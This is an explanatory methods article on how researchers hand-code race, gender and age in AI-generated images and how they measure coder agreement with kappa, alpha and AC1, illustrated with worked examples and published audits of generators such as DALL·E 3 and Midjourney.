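# Hand-coding race and gender in AI-generated images and rankings: coder agreement, reconciliation and error

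## How are people in generated images and lists counted by race and gender?

A text-to-image generator is an AI model that turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. If the prompt is "a photo of a doctor", the model has to give the doctor an apparent age, gender and race that are not in the prompt. Realistic generators became available to the public in 2022, and researchers soon began to study who appears in the pictures and who is missing. These studies, called audits, collect a system's outputs and test whether they treat or depict demographic groups differently.

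Before researchers can count people by race and gender, they have to label the people in each image. The survey *Gender Bias Evaluation in Text-to-image Generation* (2024) describes two ways to do this. Some researchers run a gender classifier on the generated faces, and others have people look at the images and record what they see. People who assign labels this way are called coders. They do much the same with an AI system's ranked list of job candidates, recording the apparent race and gender behind each name or photograph.

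### One audit from prompt to percentage

*Gender bias in text-to-image generative artificial intelligence* (Weinmann, Messingschlager and Appel, 2026) reports a simple audit that is easy to follow. The three researchers, psychologists at the University of Würzburg, preregistered the study by recording their hypotheses and methods in advance.

The researchers started with five prompts, which all began "color portrait photograph of a" and ended with "person", "competent person", "warm person", "man" or "woman". The adjectives come from a theory in social psychology that people judge one another mainly by warmth and competence, and that stereotypes credit women with warmth and men with competence.

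An image generator produces a different picture each time it runs, so a single image shows little about what it usually produces. The team therefore ran every prompt many times on three generators (DALL·E 3, Midjourney 6.1 and Stable Diffusion SDXL), first in early March 2025 and again four weeks later, in case the first results were temporary. This produced 1,344 images. Only 576 of them could be used to measure how often women appear: 64 per generator for each of the three "person" prompts. The prompts for the other 768 specified a gender, and the team used those images to compare smiles, head tilts and face size.

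The study's codebook, the written list of categories and the rules for assigning them, had two categories for gender, "representing a woman" and "representing a man". The first author coded all the images, and the second author independently coded 20 percent of them. They agreed on every image they both coded, so they didn't need reconciliation, which is any procedure that turns conflicting labels into one. Further coding details are in an online supplement, and the article doesn't mention coder training. If the 20 percent refers to the 576 images, both authors coded about 115 of them. Finding no disagreements in 115 images is still compatible with a true disagreement rate of up to about 2.6 percent, but that is much smaller than the differences the study found.

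| Share of images showing a woman | DALL·E 3 | Stable Diffusion | Midjourney | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "person" | 48.4% | 87.5% | 84.4% | 73.4% |
| "warm person" | 45.3% | 81.3% | 87.5% | 71.4% |
| "competent person" | 28.1% | 0% | 42.2% | 23.4% |

With the word "competent" in the prompt, the share of women fell from 73 to 23 percent and the share of men rose from 27 to 77 percent, a little less than threefold. The paper reports that a man was 9.03 times more likely under that prompt, but 9.03 is a ratio of odds.

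The final step is to compare the percentages with a benchmark distribution, usually real-world figures such as a census or a workforce survey. Weinmann and colleagues instead used an even split. They ran a binomial test on each percentage, which gives the probability of a split at least that uneven if a fair coin toss decided each image. A fair coin could well produce DALL·E's 31 women and 33 men for "person", or Midjourney's 27 women and 37 men for "competent person". But with 64 images, a split has to reach about 41 to 23 to be statistically significant, so a non-significant result is weak evidence of balance.

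The team had predicted that men would outnumber women under the plain "person" prompt, as earlier audits had found for occupations, but women outnumbered men. They suggest that companies may have corrected their models, or that the phrase "color portrait" may produce more images of women. Companies keep changing their generators, so findings about any one of them go out of date much faster than findings about how people code race and gender.

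### What a label records

When a census counts doctors by race, it uses self-identified attributes, which come from the doctors' own answers. A coder labeling an image records perceived attributes, meaning the race, gender or age that a viewer attributes to a person. With photographs of real people, the two can differ, and a researcher can find out how often by asking the people pictured. A generated face depicts no real person with an ancestry or self-description, so there is no true race for the coder's label to match. Weinmann and colleagues make this point about gender, writing that fictitious people have no identities and that "visual properties are the only reference point".

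Reliability is the degree to which repeated or independent coding gives the same labels, and validity is the degree to which the labels capture what the study claims to measure. The Würzburg coders agreed perfectly on the items they both coded, but that alone can't establish validity, because two coders who both wrote "man" for every person with short hair would also agree perfectly.

Whether the labels are valid also depends on the claim they support. If the claim is that people who look at a generator's pictures of engineers will mostly see White men, the labels are valid when they match what viewers see, which a researcher could check with a larger and more varied group of viewers. If the claim is that the generator shows fewer Latino builders than the workforce contains, the study is comparing coders' perceptions with workers' self-identification. Some builders who identify as Latino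 in the workforce survey look White to strangers, and a coder working from their photographs would count them as White. A generator that exactly reproduced the faces of the actual workforce would therefore seem to underrepresent Latino workers.

Döring, Le and Shevtsova (2026) published a codebook for AI-generated informational images, such as pictures for news, teaching or health campaigns. To check reliability, two trained coders independently labelled 60 images from a sample of 600. To support validity, Döring and colleagues cite the research literature from which they took their categories. This gives some reason to think the categories are sensible, but only a test with readers of, say, a health brochure could show whether they see the same people as female that a coder labels "female-appearing".

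### One coder, 2,800 images

In *Unveiling Bias*, Cordero, Zhao and colleagues at Fordham University in New York studied far more than the Würzburg team but checked far less of their work. They wrote 28 prompts on occupations, activities and character traits ("Show me a picture of a person playing video games") and generated 100 images for each with DALL-E 3. The abstract credits "human reviewers" with the labels, but according to the methods section, a single researcher labelled all 2,800 images.

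Only one person coded the data, so agreement between coders can't be measured, and the paper's stated limitations don't include this. Any personal habit of that coder affects the whole dataset. This may matter little for gender, but it could matter a good deal for race. The coder classified 36 percent of the people dancing as Middle Eastern, 21 percent as "Latin" and 5 percent as White, and a second coder might have separated these categories differently. The rows for maids and mechanics are also identical to the decimal for both gender and race, so the surprising result that 89 percent of DALL-E's mechanics are women may be a copying error.

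The larger difference from the Würzburg study is the benchmark. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes audits that compare images with equal shares from audits that compare them with real-world proportions. Generators tend to do badly by the second standard. The survey cites an audit by Naik and Nushi (2023) in which only 8 of 43 occupations came within five percent of US workforce figures. But the two standards can lead to opposite conclusions about the same images. In the Fordham data, 47.5 percent of the doctors are men, which is close to even. Among practising US doctors the figure was about 63 percent, so DALL-E showed too many women by the workforce standard. The result for race also depends on the benchmark. White people make up 47 percent of the Fordham images, which is below their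 share of the US population (60 to 72 percent, by the paper's figures) and far above their share of the world population (about 15 percent).

Choosing a standard is partly a moral question. Döring and colleagues note that diverse pictures of surgeons may encourage more people to become surgeons but may also hide how unequal the profession still is.

An auditor who chooses real-world figures as a benchmark still has to find figures that fit the images. Cordero and colleagues compared "musician" with the membership of American orchestras, and "a person in a corporate meeting" with the racial make-up of corporate boards. Several of their other benchmarks come from Zippia, a careers website. Cordero and colleagues used the category "Other" for images whose race the coder could not identify, yet they compared it with the share of real workers who belong to some other race. Adding the published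 gaps back to the image percentages gives benchmark shares that total between 112 and 124 percent for each of maids, mechanics and waiters, probably because the source counts Latino workers once as Latino and again under a race.

A medical audit shows how much a mismatch of this sort can matter. In *Generative AI in Medicine*, 75.6 percent of the generated specialists in internal medicine looked White, against 44.2 percent of the real ones, a gap of 31 points. But the race of 25.9 percent of the real doctors was "other or unknown", a label that only 4.1 percent of the images received. Leave that category out on both sides and the figures become roughly 80 and 60 percent. The gap shrinks by a third, though it is still large. (The calculation assumes that the doctors in the "other or unknown" group resemble the rest, which nobody knows.)

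### Choices that a codebook forces

The Würzburg codebook was short because it did not cover race. Boston University's *AI-Generated News Headline Image Codebook* was meant to be thorough. Bonna, Huang and colleagues (2025) used it in *DebiasPI* to code pictures that DALL-E 3 had made for invented headlines about career success.

| | Race | If race is unclear | Gender | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
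| Weinmann and colleagues | not coded | – | woman, man | not coded |
| Cordero and colleagues | White, Black, Asian, Latin, Middle Eastern | "Other" | male, female; unclear cases dropped | not coded |
| Boston University | nine groups, or "two or more races" | no option | male, female, unable to distinguish | 1–18, 19–35, 36–64, 65+ |
| Döring and colleagues | not coded; three skin tones instead | "not codable" | female-, male- or non-binary-appearing, not codable | child, adolescent, adult, older adult, not codable |

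The Boston University codebook defines most of its races by origin. A White person has "origins in any of the original peoples of Europe", and an Indigenous person is one who identifies as Indigenous and whose community accepts them. Coders can't see either of these in a picture, so they have to rely on an appendix of photographs, with Angela Merkel and Prince William for White and Narendra Modi among the examples for South Asian. In practice, they pick the group whose examples the face most resembles.

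It is unsettled whether Latino is a race. The 2020 US census asked about Hispanic origin in a separate question, so one person could be both Latino and White. Most image audits allow only one label. *Demographic Representation of Generative Artificial Intelligence Images of Physicians* lists Latino as an option alongside White, Black and Asian, while the table of results in *Generative AI in Medicine* has no Latino column. The Boston codebook lists people of Caribbean origin under Latino, but it also lists Jamaicans, Haitians and Bahamians under Black, and the coder must select one.

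Some researchers decline to code race from images. *Representation Matters*, a study of stock photographs of breastfeeding, calls it problematic to presume race from an image because doing so assumes that people of one race look alike, and it records skin colour instead. Döring and colleagues also code skin tone, which has its own difficulties.

Whether coders have an option for unclear cases affects the counts. Boston's coders can answer that they cannot distinguish a person's gender, but they have no such option for race. When they are unsure of someone's race, they must guess or choose "two or more races", so that category mixes people who look mixed with people the coder couldn't place. The Fordham category "Other" has a similar problem. A separate "not codable" category avoids this but makes the sample smaller.

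Weinmann and colleagues considered using more than two gender categories and concluded that nobody could feasibly classify a person as trans or non-binary by sight. Döring and colleagues include a "non-binary or gender-diverse-appearing" code, separate from "not codable". This seems more inclusive, but it requires coders to have some idea of what a non-binary person looks like, which is itself a stereotype.

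Age bands are hard to apply because they have exact cutoffs and a face doesn't show an exact age. The Boston codebook defines seniors as 65 and over, yet its example photograph of a 60-year-old is listed under "Seniors". Coders disagree even with only two age bands. In *Demographic Disparities in AI-Generated Versus Search-Engine-Sourced Images of Ophthalmologists*, they only had to decide whether each person was under or over 50, and age still caused more disagreements than any other attribute, 102 in 1,000 generated images.

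Studies differ in how they handle images with more than one person. *Demographic Representation* discarded physician images with several faces and generated new ones. *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025) dropped images with no person or with several people of different genders. This simplifies the count, but it removes the scenes in which men and women appear together, and some prompts will produce more of those than others. Döring and colleagues let the coder either choose one focal person or number everyone and code each in turn.

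In one experiment by Bonna and colleagues, DALL-E 3 produced two-panel pictures for 93 of 200 headlines, showing a person before success on one side and after it on the other. The two figures were not always recognisably the same person. In 14 images the skin tone changed, always from darker to lighter. This was among the study's most striking findings, but a codebook with a single entry for the subject's race cannot record it. For later experiments, Bonna and colleagues changed the prompt to ask for a single person facing forward.

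A codebook also needs a rule, set before counting starts, for whether to assign a race to figures that aren't quite human, such as a wooden puppet. Cordero and colleagues cite a "Pinocchio" figure among their examples of White men whom DALL-E associates with dishonesty. Weinmann and colleagues largely avoided the question by asking for photographs.

### What merging categories does

Researchers often code in finer categories than they report. Raza, Powers and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting Away Stereotypes*, generated about 500 images of people in five occupations, half of them with an added instruction to "ensure diversity across gender and ethnicity". They report results for three races (Asian, Black and White), but the coding scheme in their appendix has seven labels (White, Black, East Asian, South Asian, Middle Eastern, Latino, and other or unknown) and an "ambiguous" option for gender.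 They say they analysed fewer categories because, with ten images per combination of generator, occupation and prompt, the rarer groups were too small to analyse, and because broad groups are easier to code consistently.

The seven labels were reduced to three by merging two and dropping others. Merging East and South Asian into one group loses detail and counts coders who split over those two labels as agreeing. Leaving out Latino, Middle Eastern and unidentified people is more serious, because the percentages were then recalculated over the remaining images.

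Leaving out images with rarer race labels can distort the results, as the paper's figures for nurses generated by FLUX.1-dev show. The plain prompt gave 10 percent Asian, 0 percent Black and 90 percent White. With the diversity instruction, the split was 17, 0 and 83. Since there were at most ten images, 17 and 83 percent can only mean one Asian nurse and five White ones. If the generator made ten, as the paper states, four are missing, presumably because they had one of the rarer labels. Counted over all ten images, the White share fell from 90 to 50 percent, but the published table shows a fall only to 83 percent, which makes the instruction look nearly useless. The omission affects the two prompts unequally because an instruction to vary ethnicity will tend to produce more of the people left out.

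### Who does the coding

In the Würzburg and Fordham studies, the researchers did their own coding. Researchers who code their own images cost little and know the codebook well, but they also know the predicted result and, unless someone hides the prompts, which prompt produced each picture. Two of the Würzburg team's predictions about gender counts failed, which is some reassurance that the coders' expectations did not determine the counts.

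Other teams recruit experts, though often not experts in judging race or gender. In *Visual representation bias in artificial intelligence–generated depictions*, two anaesthesiologists coded 4,400 images of hospital staff for sex, age group, skin tone, ethnicity and professional rank. Their training plausibly helps them tell a trainee from a head of department, but it is hard to see how it helps them judge ethnicity. Raza and colleagues used four coders with backgrounds in computer science, sociology and media studies, which at least include the study of how pictures stereotype people.

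Larger sets of images tend to require more coders. *Demographic inaccuracies and biases in the depiction of patients* used twelve coders for 9,060 images. Naik and Nushi's audit covered two generators and four attributes (gender, race, age and geographical location), and a workload like that makes crowd workers, who are paid by the task through an online platform, attractive. They make it affordable to collect several opinions on each image, and they don't know the hypothesis. But researchers can seldom train them for long, and a worker in a hurry may give the first answer that comes to mind. This is a problem if the codebook defines ten races, but hardly one if the aim is to learn what an ordinary viewer sees at a glance.

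Sufian, Distante and colleagues (2025), in *T2IBias*, chose coders for their variety. Nine people aged 25 to 55, of both genders, each labelled all 5,000 images from five generators, and the majority label was used. A varied panel is sensible because it keeps any single group's perceptions from determining the labels. However, *T2IBias* lists the coders as Black, Latino-Hispanic, Middle Eastern, South Asian and White, with none who were East Asian or Southeast Asian, although the codebook required them to tell East Asian from Southeast Asian faces. For one generator, QWEN-Image, the panel labelled the people in 95 to 99 percent of images as East Asian for every profession except politician.

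## How is agreement between coders calculated?

Researchers check how consistently coders apply a codebook by having two or more of them label the same images independently. The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of images that the coders labeled the same way. It is easy to understand but hard to interpret, because coders sometimes agree by chance. Two people who chose between "man" and "woman" by tossing coins would agree on about half the images.

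### Cohen's kappa

In 1960 Jacob Cohen proposed a coefficient, kappa, that corrects for lucky agreement:

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Kappa is (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe), where Po is the observed agreement and Pe is the agreement expected by chance. The numerator is how much the coders' agreement exceeded chance, and the denominator is the most it could have exceeded chance. Kappa is 1 when the coders agree on everything, 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less often than that.

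Cohen estimated Pe as the agreement expected if each coder used every label as often as before but assigned the labels without looking at the images. For each category, he multiplied the two coders' shares of images given that label, then added the products.

Suppose two coders label 200 generated portraits as White or non-White:

| | Coder B: White | Coder B: non-White | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
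| Coder A: White | 184 | 6 | 190 |
| Coder A: non-White | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Total | 190 | 10 | 200 |

They agree on 184 + 4 = 188 images, so Po is 0.94. Each coder uses "White" for 95 percent of the images and "non-White" for 5 percent, so Pe is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905. Kappa is therefore (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) = 0.035 / 0.095, or 0.37.

If the generator had produced a balanced set, the coders might agree that 94 images show White people and 94 show non-White people, and disagree on 12 images as before. Agreement would still be 94 percent. But each coder would now use each label half the time, so Pe would be only 0.5, and kappa would be (0.94 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.88.

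The difference comes from prevalence, meaning how common a label is. When two coders both give nearly every item the same label, they have to agree on most items. *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa* (Vach and Gerke, 2023) gives the example of two coders who each apply a label to 15 percent of the items. They can disagree on at most 30 percent, so their agreement can't fall below 70 percent. In the mostly White set, each coder picked out ten non-White people. If they had picked ten different people each, with no overlap, they would still have agreed on 90 percent of the images, which makes 94 percent much less impressive.

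For the same percent agreement, kappa tends to be lower the more a generator's output is skewed toward one group. This matters for image audits because such a skew is often their main finding.

Kappa is uninformative when coders give nearly every item the same label. If one coder labels everyone White and the other labels 95 percent White, observed and expected agreement are both 95 percent, and kappa is zero. This happened in *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of AI harms reported on social media, where kappa was 0.000 for some sets of items because one coder had used only the dominant label. If both coders give every item the same label, the formula becomes zero divided by zero. *The development and evaluation of the Patient-Controlled Admission Fidelity Checklist* reports both problems from a test in which eight people applied a checklist to hospital records. They agreed completely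 on five items, so kappa could not be reported, and on another item they reached 97 percent agreement with a kappa of 0.027. An auditor would have the same problem coding gender in the Würzburg study's Stable Diffusion images of a "competent person", none of which showed a woman.

### More coders, missing labels and ordered categories

Cohen's kappa works for two coders who label the same images. For larger panels, many researchers use Fleiss' kappa, published in 1971. It starts from the share of coder pairs who agree on each image. Nine coders form 36 pairs. If seven of them label a person White and two label the person Latino, 21 pairs agree on White and one pair agrees on Latino, so agreement on that image is 22 out of 36, or 61 percent. Po is the average of these shares over all images.

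To calculate Pe, Fleiss pooled all the coders' labels, found each category's share, squared the shares and added them up. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, point out that Fleiss' kappa therefore extends Scott's pi, a two-coder coefficient from 1955, rather than Cohen's kappa.

Pooling the labels also avoids an oddity in Cohen's kappa, which can rise when the coders' disagreements all go in one direction. Suppose coder A had called all 12 disputed people in the mostly White set White, and coder B had called them all non-White. The coders would clearly be applying different standards for who counts as White, yet kappa would rise from 0.368 to 0.380, while Scott's pi would stay at 0.368. Hayes and Krippendorff consider this a serious flaw in kappa, though the effect is small here.

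In its original form, Fleiss' kappa needs the same number of labels for every image. Large projects often can't provide that, because coders skip images or each see only part of the collection. Krippendorff's alpha allows for such gaps. It is calculated from disagreements:

α = 1 − Do / De

Do is the observed disagreement, and De is the disagreement expected if someone shuffled all the labels among the images. Any image with at least two labels counts. An image with one label drops out, since there is nothing to compare it with. With two coders and no gaps, alpha is almost identical to Scott's pi. (James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures for language researchers, equates it with Cohen's kappa, which is only approximately right.)

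The calculated agreement also depends on how researchers treat a "not codable" label. If they treat it as a category, two coders who both choose it count as agreeing. If they treat it as a missing label, they drop the hardest images to code from the calculation, and agreement will probably look higher than it was.

Ordinary kappa treats all disagreements as equal, even when the categories are ordered, as with age bands or shades of skin. Two coders who place someone in neighbouring age bands count as disagreeing just as much as two who choose "child" and "senior". Cohen's weighted kappa, from 1968, gives partial credit for smaller disagreements. With four age bands, linear weights give two-thirds credit for a difference of one band and one-third for two, while quadratic weights give eight-ninths and five-ninths. A weighted kappa is therefore hard to interpret unless the researchers also report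 the weights.

Alpha can account for the order of categories by giving more weight to disagreements between categories that are further apart. Hayes and Krippendorff illustrate this with five coders who judged 40 newspaper articles on a political race, using a four-point scale from sure loser to likely winner. The coders supplied 159 of the 200 possible labels. Alpha was 0.76 when it accounted for order and 0.48 when it did not, because most disagreements were only one step apart.

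### Is a low kappa a defect or a warning?

Many statisticians regard a kappa of 0.37 alongside 94 percent agreement as a paradox, and some regard it as a defect. Kilem Gwet, a statistician, designed a coefficient called AC1 to avoid it. AC1 has the same form as kappa but a different chance term. With two categories, the term is

Pe = 2π(1 − π)

where π is the average share of images that the coders put in one of the categories. In the mostly White set, π is 0.95 and Pe is 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.095. AC1 is (0.94 − 0.095) / (1 − 0.095) = 0.845 / 0.905, or about 0.93. For more categories, *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (2017) gives the general version: multiply each category's share by one minus that share, add up the results, and divide by the number of categories minus one.

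| | Number of coders | Images with missing labels | Ordered categories | Mostly White set | Balanced set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | two, or an average over pairs | needs two labels per image | no partial credit | 94% | 94% |
| Cohen's kappa | two | needs both coders' labels | weighted version | 0.37 | 0.88 |
| Fleiss' kappa | two or more | needs equal numbers of labels | no partial credit | 0.37 | 0.88 |
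| Krippendorff's alpha | two or more | uses images with two or more labels | ordinal version | 0.37 | 0.88 |
| Gwet's AC1 | two or more | uses images with one or more labels | related coefficient, AC2 | 0.93 | 0.88 |

In *Agreement Coefficients for Nominal Ratings*, Gwet objects that kappa's chance term assumes coders label every item independently of its content. The figure of 90.5 percent is the probability of agreement under that assumption, but the coders looked at the 200 images, and most of their agreements were not luck. Gwet's model assumes instead that coders are sure about most images and toss a fair coin over the rest. Nobody can observe how many images are uncertain, so Gwet estimates the number from the balance of the labels, reasoning that an even split may be a sign of guessing. For the mostly White set, the estimate is 19 percent of the images. Coin tosses produce agreement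 on half of those, which gives the 9.5 percent in the formula.

An earlier edition of the chapter also recommends keeping images that only one coder labelled, because they help to estimate how common each category is, even though they can't be used to measure agreement.

Vach and Gerke reject AC1 as a replacement for kappa. They show that with two categories, 2π(1 − π) is also the probability that two independent coders *disagree*, and they find it counterintuitive to compare observed agreement with expected disagreement. As a result, AC1 rises as the labels become more lopsided, while kappa falls. AC1 is higher for the mostly White set (0.93) than for the balanced one (0.88), although coders can agree more easily on a mostly White set.

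AC1 can also be high when coders disagree about which people are non-White. Two coders who ignored the pictures and labelled a random 95 percent of them White would score about 0.90 on average. If each coder labelled ten of 200 people non-White, with no person in common, AC1 would still be 0.89, while kappa would be −0.05. I think this is the strongest reason not to report AC1 alone when auditing a generator whose images mostly show one group.

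A low kappa is a problem for some claims but not others. In the mostly White set, the White share would be 98 percent if all 12 disputed people were White and 92 percent if none were, so the finding that White people dominate holds either way. But the number of non-White people could be anywhere from 4 to 16, which is too wide a range to support a claim that this generator shows half as many of them as a rival does. The low kappa reflects uncertainty about the rare group, and it is easy to misread as a sign that the whole dataset is unreliable.

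Menzner and Leidner (2026), in *Multi-Label Agreement*, cite simulations in which AC1 varied less than kappa from sample to sample, but they do not favor either one and stress that the coefficients measure different things. They advise researchers to choose a main coefficient before seeing the results, to report percent agreement and the frequency of each label beside it, and to look at agreement on each label separately. Agreement on each label best explains the low kappa. In the mostly White set, the coders applied "non-White" 20 times between them, and 8 of those labels (40 percent) matched. For "White", 97 percent of the labels matched.

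### Where "substantial agreement" comes from

Researchers often describe kappa in words, most commonly using the scale from *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (Landis and Koch, 1977). Landis and Koch attached words to ranges of kappa to discuss their running example, and they called the divisions "clearly arbitrary". In the example, two neurologists, one in Winnipeg and one in New Orleans, sorted patients into four classes from certain to doubtful multiple sclerosis. They agreed on 43 percent of the Winnipeg patients and 48 percent of the New Orleans patients, giving kappas of about 0.21 and 0.30.

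McHugh (2012), writing for medical researchers, proposed a stricter scale and mistakenly credited the older one to Cohen.

| Kappa | Landis and Koch | McHugh |
|---|---|---|
| below 0 | poor | none |
| 0 to 0.20 | slight | none |
| 0.21 to 0.40 | fair | minimal |
| 0.41 to 0.60 | moderate | weak |
| 0.61 to 0.80 | substantial | moderate |
| 0.81 to 0.90 | almost perfect | strong |
| above 0.90 | almost perfect | almost perfect |

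(From 0.40 to 0.80, McHugh's boundaries are 0.01 lower than the table shows.) Krippendorff's textbook on content analysis sets cut-offs instead of using verbal labels, with a minimum alpha of 0.800, or 0.667 for tentative conclusions. A coefficient of 0.65 is therefore "substantial" to Landis and Koch, "moderate" to McHugh and too low for Krippendorff.

McHugh's call for higher standards may be sensible, but the reasoning behind it doesn't support it. McHugh argues that 61 percent agreement would leave almost 40 percent of the data faulty, which no clinical laboratory could accept, but a kappa of 0.61 does not mean 61 percent agreement. McHugh also suggests squaring kappa to estimate how much of the data is accurate. For the mostly White set, that gives 14 percent, although the coders agreed on 94 percent of the images.

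No single cut-off for coder agreement suits every study, because the acceptable amount of disagreement depends on the size of the difference the researchers want to detect. More disagreement is acceptable in an audit that finds 95 percent men than in one that finds 53 percent.

Landis and Koch's labels are even less suitable for AC1, which is usually higher than kappa for the same data. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability coefficients* (2013), which Gwet co-wrote, one pair of clinicians diagnosing schizoid personality disorder had a kappa of 0.565 and an AC1 of 0.757. On Landis and Koch's scale, their agreement was "moderate" by kappa and "substantial" by AC1. Vach and Gerke say researchers should not apply the scale to AC1 at all.

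*AnyGroundBench* (2026), a set of tests for AI models that analyse video, continues this practice by describing AC1 values between 0.782 and 0.947 as "substantial to near-perfect". The lowest value was for surgery videos, where two people checking the quality of the data agreed on 83 percent of their decisions. If each decision was a simple accept or reject, those figures imply a Scott's pi between 0.1 and 0.3, which Landis and Koch would call slight or fair.

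### How precise is the kappa of 0.37?

A kappa from 200 images is an estimate of what the coders would achieve on all the images that the generator might produce. McHugh gives a simple formula for its standard error, the typical size of the sampling error:

SE = √[Po(1 − Po) / n] / (1 − Pe)

With n = 200, the standard error is 0.0168 / 0.095, or 0.177. A 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from 0.02 to 0.71. McHugh's formula treats Pe as known, although it is also estimated from the sample. Fleiss, Cohen and Everitt published a fuller formula in 1969 that allows for this and gives an interval from 0.09 to 0.65. On Landis and Koch's scale, this interval runs from "slight" to "substantial".

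For the balanced set, both formulas give an interval from 0.81 to 0.95. The interval for the mostly White set is much wider because only 16 of its 200 images received a non-White label from either coder. If both coders had labeled two more of the disputed people non-White, kappa would have been 0.52. To narrow the interval to 0.1 on either side, the coders would need to label about 1,600 images with the same mix. Many teams double-code only a fraction of their images. A fifth of this set would be 40 images, in which each coder would label about two people non-White.

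Hayes and Krippendorff use bootstrapping for alpha, in which a computer draws thousands of new samples from the existing labels and recalculates the coefficient each time. In their newspaper example, the interval for alpha was 0.71 to 0.81. They estimated a 95 percent chance that the true alpha was below 0.80 and a 1 percent chance that it was below 0.70. They consider these probabilities more useful than the common test of whether agreement is better than chance, because coders can agree more often than chance would predict and still produce data too unreliable to use.

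*Large Sample Variance of Fleiss Generalized Kappa* (Gwet) shows that the variance formula for Fleiss' kappa in several statistics packages, including SPSS, is not valid for confidence intervals.

### When the average hides a category

Most race codebooks have more than two categories, and a single coefficient for all of them can conceal a serious problem with one. Suppose two coders use three labels:

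| | Coder B: White | Coder B: Black | Coder B: Latino |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: White | 96 | 0 | 8 |
| Coder A: Black | 0 | 78 | 3 |
| Coder A: Latino | 8 | 3 | 4 |

The two coders agree on 178 of the 200 images, or 89 percent. The agreement expected by chance is 44 percent, so kappa is 0.80, which is respectable on any of the scales used to interpret it. But all 22 disagreements involve the Latino label. Of the 26 people whom at least one coder labeled Latino, both coders chose that label for only four.

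To find a kappa for one category, researchers reduce the table to two labels, such as "Latino" and "not Latino", and repeat the calculation. This gives 0.94 for Black, 0.84 for White and 0.21 for Latino. Menzner and Leidner show why the low agreement on Latino barely affects the overall figure. When a coefficient's chance term is calculated from the pooled labels, the coefficient is a weighted average of the categories' coefficients, with weights of 2p(1 − p), where p is the category's share of the labels. Rare categories therefore get little weight, and Latino gets about 12 percent of the total weight here.

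An audit that reported only the overall kappa of 0.80 could claim that Latino people are underrepresented, even though Latino was the one label its coders could not apply consistently. Merging Latino with White would raise kappa to 0.94 without improving anyone's coding. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects into one or more (hierarchical) categories* (2025) recommends always checking the coefficient for each category, because the overall coefficient can hide a low value for one of them.

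If a codebook lets coders tick several races for one person, and every box that both coders leave empty counts as an agreement, adding categories that nobody uses will inflate percent agreement. Menzner and Leidner compare this to the drawing that can look like either a rabbit or a duck. People may disagree about which of the two they see, but they all agree that it isn't any other animal.

### Shared errors

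All these coefficients compare coders only with one another, so a shared mistake, like coding everyone with short hair as "man", counts as agreement. James warns that oversimplified or biased guidelines can produce high agreement, and that experts with similar backgrounds may agree because they share a bias. Training can have the same effect, since coders who practise on the same example photographs learn to make the same choices, and a third coder trained the same way would probably make them too.

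## How well have coders agreed in published audits?

The two Würzburg coders agreed on the gender of everyone they both coded, and coders in most other audits agreed almost as often. Coders agreed less often on race, and sometimes hardly at all on age.

There seems to be no systematic review of how many image audits report coder agreement. The survey by Smith and colleagues describes the biases that manual audits found and the benchmarks they used, but not how reliable the coding was. The published coefficients cover only some audits and probably overstate how well coders agree in general. Audits with a single coder, like the Fordham study, have no coefficient to report, and researchers whose coders disagreed a lot have some reason to leave theirs out.

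### 1,200 hospital executives

*Gender Disparities in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Images of Hospital Leadership* (Gisselbaek, Berger-Estilita and colleagues, 2025) reports the number of coder disagreements as well as kappa, which makes its results easy to interpret. In October 2024 the team asked Midjourney 6.0, DALL-E 3 and Imagen 3 for photographs of hospital chief executives, chief medical officers, chief financial officers and chief nursing officers. Each generator produced 100 faces per job. Two coders independently labelled all 1,200 faces by gender (three options), race or ethnicity (seven options) and age (up to 40, or over 40).

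| | Disagreements | Agreement | Cohen's kappa | Generator with most disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 1 | 99.9% | 0.998 | – |
| Race/ethnicity | 176 | 85.3% | 0.670 | Midjourney (91 of 400 images) |
| Age | 226 | 81.2% | 0.605 | Imagen (111 of 400 images) |

The coders disagreed about race in 23 percent of Midjourney's images and in 11 percent of the other two generators' images combined. Variety alone doesn't explain the difference, because Imagen had the most varied faces, with 51.5 percent of its executives ultimately labelled White, against 75 percent of Midjourney's. Midjourney may have produced more faces that fall between two categories, but the published results don't show which labels the coders confused, so this can't be checked.

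The race kappa was also probably calculated on a different classification from the one in the findings. Because most of the non-White groups were small, Gisselbaek and colleagues merged them and reported only "White" and "non-White". A disagreement between two non-White labels, such as "Hispanic/Latino" and "Indian", therefore had no effect on the reported percentages. The researchers don't state which version they used for kappa, but 0.670 fits the seven categories better. If all 176 disagreements had been about White versus non-White, kappa would have been about 0.62. The published figures therefore don't show how reliably the coders separated White from non-White executives.

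As in the audit of ophthalmologist images, age caused the most disagreements even though the coders had only two options.

### Gender, race and age compared

Other audits show much the same order. In *Demographic inaccuracies and biases in the depiction of patients by artificial intelligence*, Wiegand, Jung and colleagues (2025) studied portraits of patients with 29 diseases, and two members of a panel of twelve coded each portrait. Bui, Onuh and colleagues (2026) coded 300 pictures that DALL-E made in early 2023 for the prompt "medical student". The table shows some of the audits that published a separate figure for each attribute. The figures for Raza and colleagues are Fleiss' kappas.

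| Audit | People depicted | Images | Coders per image | Gender | Race | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiegand and colleagues | patients | 9,060 | 2 | 0.963 | 0.896 | 0.792 |
| *Demographic Disparities in AI-Generated Versus Search-Engine-Sourced Images of Ophthalmologists* | ophthalmologists | 1,000 | 2 | 1.0 | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| Bui and colleagues | medical students | 300 | 2 | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.28 |
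| *Demographic Representation of Generative Artificial Intelligence Images of Physicians* | US physicians | 1,000 | at least 2 | 0.88 | 0.81 | – |
| Raza and colleagues | five occupations | about 500 | at least 2 | 0.82 | 0.74 | – |
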